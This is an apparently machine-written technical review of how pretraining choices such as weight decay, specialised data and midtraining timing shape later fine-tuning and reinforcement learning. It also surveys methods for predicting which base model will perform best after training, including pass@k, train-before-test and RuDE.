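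Han and colleagues found that with stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily read the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activations. The matrices that determine which tokens attend to which had a lower rank, about half as high at λ = 1.0, so the model used simpler attention patterns. The gap between its loss on training text and on unseen text was also smaller. Any of these differences might make a model easier to adapt, but none has been isolated as the cause. The main experiments don't measure flatness, so they don't show whether weight decay works by making the weights flatter.

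The word "plasticity" can also mislead, because researchers use it differently. Han and colleagues measure how well a model does on the new task, but don't measure how much it forgets. Rofin and colleagues describe sharp, overtrained models as more plastic because new training easily changes their weights. Strong weight decay is therefore a promising way to get a model that learns well, but these results don't show that it also protects old abilities.

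### Specialised data from the start

The choice of pretraining data also affects later training. A company with a small specialist dataset normally saves it for fine-tuning. In specialised pretraining, the company instead mixes the dataset into the general text from the beginning, repeats it many times, and then fine-tunes on it as usual.

The main tests used 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The three specialist datasets covered chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. Specialist data made up between 0.1% and 5% of pretraining. At 5%, the model had trained on its entire dataset about 33 times before fine-tuning began.

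All the models were then fine-tuned on the specialist dataset until their loss on unseen specialist text stopped improving. The models pretrained with this data still had lower final losses, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On music, specialised pretraining matched the standard model's final result with 57% as many pretraining tokens. Although the differences in loss were small, mixing 2% specialist data into pretraining raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on maths problems and 4 on music theory.

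Early mixing seems to help by preventing memorisation. Fine-tuning on the small dataset alone began to overfit after about five passes, but when the dataset was mixed with general text during pretraining, the model benefited from far more passes. The model also had less left to learn when fine-tuning began, and it forgot less of the general text. This fits the formula above, since a model that starts closer to its target doesn't have to move its weights as far. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into fine-tuning helped the standard model but did not close the gap.

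Adding smaller datasets early in pretraining can be a mistake. Music datasets of 3 million and 30 million tokens were repeated so often in long runs that the models overfitted during pretraining. The 30-million-token set worked better when it was added only for the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share, or about seven passes. The 3-million-token set was too small even for this approach.

On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with specialised pretraining beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned on them. On music it closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes, and on chemistry 23%. The smaller model costs less to run, and by one estimate the savings cover its extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. This has led some to argue that fine-tuning a larger general model saves money on training but costs more overall.

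I don't think the comparison shows that most people who adapt open-weight models should abandon them. Its 3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on only 200 billion tokens, while anyone can download a model of that size pretrained on trillions. A company would need to beat the downloadable model to justify pretraining its own. The results are better evidence about when to introduce specialist data than about whether to use an open-weight model.

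### When midtraining begins

Liu and colleagues, who found that midtraining on code improved later fine-tuning on Python, also varied when they introduced the code and how much they used. They pretrained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens. They introduced code at points between 12 billion and 105 billion tokens, and it made up 10% to 80% of the data from then on.

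The largest share of code worked best when it was introduced earliest. When code was introduced after 105 billion tokens, an 80% share did much worse than a 10% share. A larger share also didn't make up for a later start. Introducing 10% code after 42 billion tokens worked better than 20% after 63 billion, which worked better than 30% after 84 billion, although the two later mixes contained about 13 billion tokens of code and the first only about 9 billion.

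Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has a "plasticity window", after which it adapts less easily to large amounts of new material. But they lowered the learning rate throughout the run, so updates were smaller when the model trained on the code added late. Someone doing continued pretraining can raise the rate again, so the experiment doesn't show that a released checkpoint can no longer learn a new field.

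They also compared midtraining with switching entirely to code for the end of the run. The table shows results for the 160-million-parameter model after fine-tuning on Python. Lower is better in both columns.

| Pretraining | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code from 83 billion tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |

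The midtrained model saw only about half as much code as the one that switched completely, yet it learned Python better and kept more of its general ability. It also started training on code much earlier, so the test can't separate the effect of starting early from that of keeping general text in the mix. Someone adapting a released model can keep general text in the mix but can't copy the early start.

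### Without access to the pretraining run

Someone who downloads a model can't change the learning rate, weight decay or data used to train it, but if the developer has released intermediate checkpoints, the user can fine-tune more than one and compare the results. A checkpoint from before the learning rate fell may adapt better than its benchmark scores suggest. However, it may not have been trained on the midtraining data, which could be a much larger disadvantage. Olmo 3's maths score more than doubled during midtraining, whereas avoiding learning-rate decay added about one point in Yano and colleagues' experiments.

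The fine-tuning learning rate is the easiest thing to adjust with any checkpoint. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of rates. Among models that reached the same training loss, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. But they didn't measure performance on unseen examples of that task, and Springer and colleagues found that at a rate low enough to prevent forgetting, a model can learn too little. Anyone adapting a model should therefore try several rates and test both old and new abilities at each.

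Developers can also make the change from pretraining data to fine-tuning data less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned overtrained checkpoints in three ways: on instruction data alone, with a constant share of pretraining text, and with a gradual shift from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss. The last two methods did well on the new task and suffered less from overtraining. Both need text similar to the original pretraining data, which is easiest to get for a fully open model.

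For a specialist dataset of tens of millions of tokens, the late-mixing result suggests adding a stage of continued pretraining before fine-tuning, using mostly general text with about 1% specialist data. The test used a half-finished research model rather than a commercial release, so a small trial is advisable. A team that can train on billions of tokens could also use SAM for that stage. Watts and colleagues applied SAM to a checkpoint that had not yet been midtrained, so it may work less well on a base model whose developer has already finished lowering the learning rate.

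## What reinforcement learning needs from the starting checkpoint

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. If it never solves a problem, training has no correct answer to make more likely, however carefully the developer designed the reward. The starting checkpoint therefore has to succeed at the task at least occasionally. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this requirement because the training data supplies the answers.

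GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. A group of eight then contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^8

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 15% of its groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. At a 20% chance, 83% do. On 10,000 such problems, both models write 80,000 answers, but the first learns from about 1,500 problems and the second from about 8,300.

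Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the lack of signal is worst for problems just beyond a model's ability, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. Some algorithms give each wrong answer a fixed penalty instead of comparing it with the rest of its group, so a model can learn from eight wrong answers, but only which answers to avoid.

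### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. The model with a 2% chance per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100), so it can solve the problem but rarely does. The table compares pass@100 with the share of groups that give GRPO a learning signal.

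| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 15% | 87% |
| 20% | 83% | 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 100% |

Very easy problems waste attempts too, as the last row shows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) recommends training on problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within several, and choosing new problems as the model improves.

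For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems, and the ranking of two models can change as k grows. Suppose that on a test of ten problems, model A has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while model B has a 90% chance on six and no chance on the other four. B scores higher on pass@1, by 54% to 20%, but A scores higher on pass@100, by about 100% to 60%.

Researchers use pass@100 to estimate which problems a model can solve at least occasionally. A high score is of little direct use to someone who can't tell which of the 100 answers is right.

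### The case that training only concentrates ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems the trained model could.

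A model that guesses often enough will get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. Coding tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones. By contrast, distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested. A starting checkpoint that can't do a task at all may therefore need distillation before reinforcement learning.

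*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence by itself, since it would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test.

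### Evidence of new ability

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at high k but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which may stop it from solving other problems.

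Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but there were more that only the original solved.

When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, using fixed penalties for wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. This is good evidence that a falling total doesn't rule out new ability. But their finished method was somewhat less accurate on single attempts, scoring 37.1% on one olympiad test where GRPO scored 39.6%, so most users would prefer the GRPO model.

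Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by pretraining 100-million-parameter models entirely on synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems needing 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those and on problems needing 15 to 20, which the original model almost never solved. The grading required every step to be correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

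In the same study, the model also needed to have seen the parts of a problem during pretraining. The researchers set some problems in a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When simple examples of the new context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that context. At 1%, it did, even for problems needing 20 operations. These models were tiny and could do only arithmetic, so the 1% figure isn't a target for real pretraining, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into longer solutions.

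Cai and colleagues tested larger models on real maths competitions. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then alternated reinforcement learning with small amounts of supervised fine-tuning, in which a teacher model wrote out solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, and the models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had previously failed in all 256 attempts.

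Because the experiment used a teacher, it tests a combined method rather than reinforcement learning alone. The scores are also strangely low. A DeepSeek reasoning model got 0% on AIME 2024 at the first attempt, far below its usual score, so it may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems with a different prompt or a longer answer limit.

### Tasks, scale and length of training

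The pessimistic studies tested models on mathematics, which pretraining covers well, and each attempt was a single answer. Models may have more to learn from tasks in which they act, see a result and act again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100, the version trained with GRPO solved 81, and a version trained with supervised fine-tuning on the same problems solved 73.

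This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do, although Zhai and colleagues regard it as proof. The GRPO model solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Its single-attempt score was also slightly lower than the original's. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing, because the GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model couldn't, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO model couldn't.

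*Composer 2 Technical Report* reports that the average score and the best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts) both rose throughout reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. Cursor trained on a much larger scale than the other studies, using a model with about a trillion parameters. It also never used the same prompt twice, whereas Chen, Zheng and colleagues reused each of theirs 20 times. New problems give a model less opportunity to settle on one way of solving a familiar set. But Cursor's result contradicts Yue and colleagues only if K is large, because even in the pessimistic studies, trained models usually outperform their starting checkpoints when given few attempts.

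Training for longer can also change the result. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. The researchers then restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps. Accuracy, scored without regard to format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger runs, or tasks with many rounds of action, would produce new abilities.

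The pessimistic result therefore seems accurate for short runs on familiar maths but unreliable for everything else. Many people who adapt models will be doing runs of this kind, with a few thousand problems and a modest budget. They should expect reinforcement learning to make existing skills more reliable. That can be very valuable, since raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 80% turns a model that is useless to most customers into a product.

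### Reasoning habits in Qwen and Llama

Two checkpoints with similar initial scores can respond very differently to reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

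The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and reasoning backwards from the target. Before training began, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Training can't reward a habit that never appears in a successful attempt, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, they fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked solutions to Countdown problems that showed the habits. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama matched or beat Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, so Llama needed the habits, not just longer output.

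They then tried continued pretraining. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again caught up with Qwen, while a version trained on similar pages without the habits improved little. The training text was smaller than the Wolof corpus that failed to teach Qwen much Wolof, so a habit probably takes far less text to teach than a language does. But Countdown requires almost no knowledge and rewards trial and error, so the same four habits may matter less elsewhere.

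### Gains from meaningless rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) found a stranger difference between the families when they trained models with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

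Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With random rewards, the updates should roughly cancel out, but clipping can bias them towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it on these problems, so strengthening that tendency raises its score.

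Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama and added that a mismatch in prompt format probably made Qwen's initial score too low, which would make it easy for any training to raise.

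*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions the memorisation account because none of the datasets it used for training is listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources. But the absence of those datasets doesn't explain how the model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open, partly because other experiments have found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

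The outcome of reinforcement learning can depend on the starting checkpoint itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares the last pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B with one taken 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Both were trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. The short period of midtraining must therefore have changed how the model responds to the same updates.

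A developer choosing a model should run a control with random rewards. If a new reward raises the score no more than random rewards do, the developer has learned only about the checkpoint. The final test should also use problems written after the model's release.

### Midtraining a weaker family

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as well as Qwen does. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B directly on maths problems, it began its answers with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit, while Qwen2.5-3B's answers grew steadily longer and more accurate.

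Researchers midtrained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens from different maths collections, then gave each copy the same reinforcement learning. Copies trained on two collections of maths web pages, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, scored similarly before reinforcement learning, with MegaMath slightly ahead. Reinforcement learning then improved the MegaMath version substantially, but the FineMath version gained little and still produced runaway answers. Adding long worked solutions raised the final scores but made training less stable.

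In the full version, Llama trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more as the rate fell. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well on maths as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

A weak model family can therefore catch up, but 220 billion tokens is more text than Thomson Reuters used for its entire continued pretraining run. Developers who can choose their starting model would do better with Qwen. For most developers, the more useful finding is that extra midtraining often improved the results of reinforcement learning without improving the model's benchmark scores beforehand. Two checkpoints with equal S(m, 0), the score before any further training, may differ widely in S(m, C), the score after it.

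### Cursor's loss-to-reward experiment

Next-token loss may measure some of what benchmarks miss. Before training Composer 2, Cursor tested whether continued pretraining on code would improve later reinforcement learning. It trained three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on small, medium and large amounts of data, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each version then went through the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run.

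The versions trained on more code had a lower loss on Cursor's own codebase after fine-tuning, and they earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Cursor can compute this loss in minutes without running any programming tasks, so it could use the loss to monitor the long continued pretraining stage before starting reinforcement learning, which takes more compute.

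The experiment has only three data points, all from one model and one data recipe. Within such a series, loss mostly reflects how much relevant code the model has read. The result doesn't show that lower loss identifies the better starting point among models from different companies, and the experiments on overtraining and weight decay found cases in which models with lower loss did worse after fine-tuning. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the experiment also doesn't show whether the weaker versions would have caught up with longer training.

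### Base models designed for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning provides more of a model's final ability than it used to, developers have reason to design pretraining around it. Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, makes this argument in *The Base Model is Dead*. Pretraining used to supply nearly all of a model's ability, and post-training taught it how to hold a conversation. Singh thinks developers should now judge a base model by how capable it can become through reinforcement learning, and that the base model should supply basic skills for reinforcement learning to combine. The synthetic arithmetic experiments support the claim about basic skills.

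Singh's examples show that companies have already changed their training data. Web text made up roughly 85% of GPT-3's training mix in 2020 but 15% for Microsoft's recent MAI-Thinking-1, which uses more code and scientific text, although the two companies may not classify text the same way. NVIDIA included conversations and question-and-answer examples in the pretraining mix for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Singh also prefers early exposure because many large models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and a sudden change of data can overload some experts and leave others idle.

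Arcee publishes base models, so it benefits if developers see them as the right starting point. Singh also offers no experiment that puts a conventional base model and a redesigned one through the same reinforcement learning. A model prepared for reasoning and tool use isn't necessarily well prepared for other work. Someone building a coding agent would probably gain from the new recipe, while someone adapting a model to Tajik or to local law may have more use for the web pages it leaves out. Singh accepts part of this, saying that the emphasis on agents reflects how people use models now and should change if that use does.

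## Predicting which model will be best after training

A developer could find the best starting point by fully training every candidate and keeping the winner, but few can afford to train a large model several times. They need a score P that is cheap to compute on the untrained candidates and puts them in the right order. For any two candidates a and b,

P(a) > P(b) should imply S(a, C) > S(b, C)

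where S(m, C) is again model m's score on the target task after training with budget C. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, set out the problem in nearly this form for base models. P doesn't have to predict how well a model will do, only which of two models will do better. Nobody has found a P that works for every pair, so researchers measure how often a given P gets the order right.

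The easiest P to obtain is a model's current benchmark score, S(m, 0). It can fail, for example, when some models have been trained more than others on the test or similar material.

### Practice with the test format

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In late 2023, developers began to report that they included instruction data and question-and-answer formats in pretraining. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

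The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant.

The newer models had probably trained on this type of task rather than memorised the questions. Researchers usually score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer text a model gives the highest probability, and the newer models had no clear lead under that method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions to list the answer options, as MMLU does, the newer models pulled ahead.

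A lead of this kind matters little to someone who plans to train the model on the task anyway, because every candidate will get the same training on the task. But the comparison holds compute equal, and a newer model that also had far more pretraining will usually still be the better choice.

### Training before testing

Train-before-test applies this correction to model comparison by fine-tuning every candidate on the same task data before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used this method to compare 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and kept the best result on separate validation data.

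They measured how well the benchmarks agreed with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A score of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would suggest. The average score rose from 0.52 without training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks agreed on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen2-7B rose from 40th, behind a version of GPT-2 from 2019, to 10th after training.

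These figures probably make the method look more useful for choosing a starting point than it is. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and any sensible test should rank the largest above the smallest. A developer normally has to choose among a few strong models of similar size, which are much harder to rank correctly.

SII & Xinxu AI's *No Second Run* (2026) offers a comparison closer to that situation. The Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII) and the company Xinxu AI pretrained a base model called 801-30B-A3B, then fine-tuned it and five other models on the same 6.33 billion tokens. The table shows average scores. The tests differed before and after fine-tuning, so only the models' rankings can be compared across columns. The specialised tests cover long documents, factual recall and learning from material in the prompt.

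| Base model | Before training | 13 general tests after | 5 specialised tests after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 | 83.8 | 20.5 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 81.3 | 28.7 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 79.9 | 10.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 68.5 | 78.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 | 78.3 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.7 | 63.5 | 10.7 |

The ordinary benchmark average before training perfectly predicted the models' order on the general tests, although 801 led Nemotron-3.5-Lightning by only 0.06 points. The average was a much worse predictor on the specialised tests, where Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell from third to last. Most people adapt a model for something specialised, so a short trial on their own task is worthwhile even when the public scores seem to clearly favour one model.

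Train-before-test could also make public leaderboards more reliable. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a game between developers who can tune their models for the test. With ordinary benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so some developer can always gain by changing strategy. If the organisers tune every model before testing, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in that equilibrium the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

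### The choice of training data

For reasoning tasks, the result of a trial can depend heavily on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% with the choice of dataset. Some tests, such as AIME, have no official training set, so whoever runs the comparison has to pick one.

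Their remedy uses reinforcement learning and almost no data. The model first learns the format by training on a single problem with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It writes several attempts at each question, and the training program rewards those that match the most common answer. Changing the single problem used in the first step altered the MATH500 score by less than 1%. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the models scored nearly the same on both, so they had not simply overfitted to the questions.

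In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after every model had gone through this procedure, and Llama models showed a similar pattern. A finished model's lead in maths may therefore be a poor reason to start from it if the developer plans to use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead, which fits the earlier finding that distillation from a stronger model adds ability that reinforcement learning often doesn't.

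The evidence has two weaknesses. The 27-point gap comes from scores in other teams' papers, so differences in test settings may account for some of it. Qwen2.5-Math is also unusually easy to improve, and improved even with random rewards.

Majority voting also has limits. If a model's most common answer is wrong, the procedure reinforces the mistake. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most legal advice. Developers with their own training data can more simply run the trial on a sample of it. The sensitivity that Wang and Heckel found is a serious problem for public rankings, but it gives developers choosing a model for their own use a reason to make the trial resemble the real training.

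### Perplexity and other indicators

Measuring a model's perplexity requires some text but no training. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's initial perplexity predicted its scores after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when they held model size constant.

Researchers made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixes and filters. They then fine-tuned all 50 and checked how often each indicator correctly predicted the better model in a pair. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

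| Indicator, measured before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with documents, five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Score on questions from memory, five examples in the prompt | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier combining all five indicators tested | 75% | 73% | 75% |

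A developer would have done better to choose the model with the worse perplexity. This is probably partly because some variants had trained on filling gaps instead of continuing text, which can help with later fine-tuning but gives a model less training in next-token prediction. Most open-weight language models are trained mainly on next-token prediction, so a developer comparing them is less likely to see such a strong reversal. Overtraining and weight decay can still make the model with the lower loss a worse starting point.

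The two studies are compatible because a larger model usually has both lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning. Perplexity can therefore rank models of different sizes well and still fail to predict which of two models of the same size will be better after fine-tuning.

Testing models on the target task before training, with a few examples in the prompt, is an unreliable way to predict which will be better afterward. For questions answered from memory, it was right only 47% of the time (fourth row of the table). Even the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time, mostly on models that finished close together. That error rate is acceptable for discarding weak candidates but too high for choosing between the last two.

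### Telling a good answer from a spoiled one

Base models are hard to test on open-ended work because they often fail to produce a proper answer. Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Qwen's maker Alibaba, avoid this with a method called RuDE, which tests whether a base model can recognise a good answer. Their score is the share of n examples in which the model gives the good response y⁺ a higher probability than a slightly worse one, y⁻:

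P(m) = (1/n) Σ 1[ log p_m(y⁺ | x) > log p_m(y⁻ | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the log-probabilities are −210 for the good response and −214 for the spoiled one, the example counts as correct because −210 is higher, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. The idea is that a model that already assigns higher probability to good responses needs to change less in post-training.

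Gemini 3 Pro writes a response that meets every item on a list of criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks it. Gemini then writes a second response of about the same length that violates one to five of the criteria. In a medical example, the second response might recommend vasopressin as a substitute for epinephrine in cardiac arrest, contrary to current guidelines, but be otherwise sound. The set has 28,683 pairs in medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. People who checked 100 of the pairs agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

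Li and colleagues scored 16 base models this way and compared the results with finished models' scores on the original open-ended benchmarks. The correlation was 0.91 for complex instructions and above 0.9 in the other fields. MMLU and similar tests correlated only weakly with the finished models' medical scores.

However, the finished models were the developers' own releases, each with different post-training. A company that can build an excellent base model usually has the staff and computing power for excellent post-training too, so the two scores would rise together even if RuDE did not measure how well a model learns. The models also ranged from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

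The better evidence comes from three base models that Li and colleagues trained themselves, with the same reinforcement learning on medical questions.

| Base model | RuDE score, medicine | Place after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 1st |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 2nd |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 3rd |

RuDE correctly ranked Qwen3-4B-Base above Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a larger model from an older generation. Ranking by size would have got that pair wrong, while ranking by release date would have put Qwen3-4B-Base first. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't validate RuDE, because a random ordering of three models is right one time in six.

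The score of 40.7% is also odd, because guessing between two responses should give about 50%. Each prompt contained two worked examples, followed by both responses labelled A and B. A weak base model may lose points by failing to choose either letter. If so, RuDE partly measures practice with a multiple-choice format, which is what makes ordinary benchmarks misleading.

Li and colleagues describe a high RuDE score as necessary but not sufficient for good post-training, and they note that the score can't predict forgetting. For now, RuDE looks most useful for narrowing a long list of base models for open-ended work, where a base model's own answers are too poor to grade.

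### Learning curves that cross

All of these methods give each model a single number, but the best model can depend on how much training data there is. SII & Xinxu AI propose fine-tuning each candidate on the same data, testing it at several points along the way, and fitting a line:

s_m(N) = b_m + k_m log₁₀(N / N₀)

N is the amount of training data so far, and N₀ is the amount at the first test. The starting level b_m is the fitted score at N₀, and the slope k_m is the number of points gained each time the data grows tenfold.

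Suppose model A scores 50 points after 1,000 training examples and gains 4 points with each tenfold increase in examples, while model B scores 41 and gains 10.

| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 54 | 51 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 61 |

The lines cross where the scores are equal:

N = N₀ × 10^((b_A − b_B) / (k_B − k_A)) = 1,000 × 10^(9/6) ≈ 32,000

A is the better choice for someone with 10,000 examples, and B is better for someone with 100,000. The same lines show how much data each model needs to reach a target score. To reach 60 points, A needs about 316,000 examples and B needs about 79,000.

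The crossing point is very sensitive to errors in the slopes. If B gains 8 points per tenfold increase in examples instead of 10, the crossing moves from 32,000 examples to 178,000. A slope estimated from a trial that stops at 10,000 examples could easily be off by that much, so the largest test should be as close to the planned amount of data as the budget allows.

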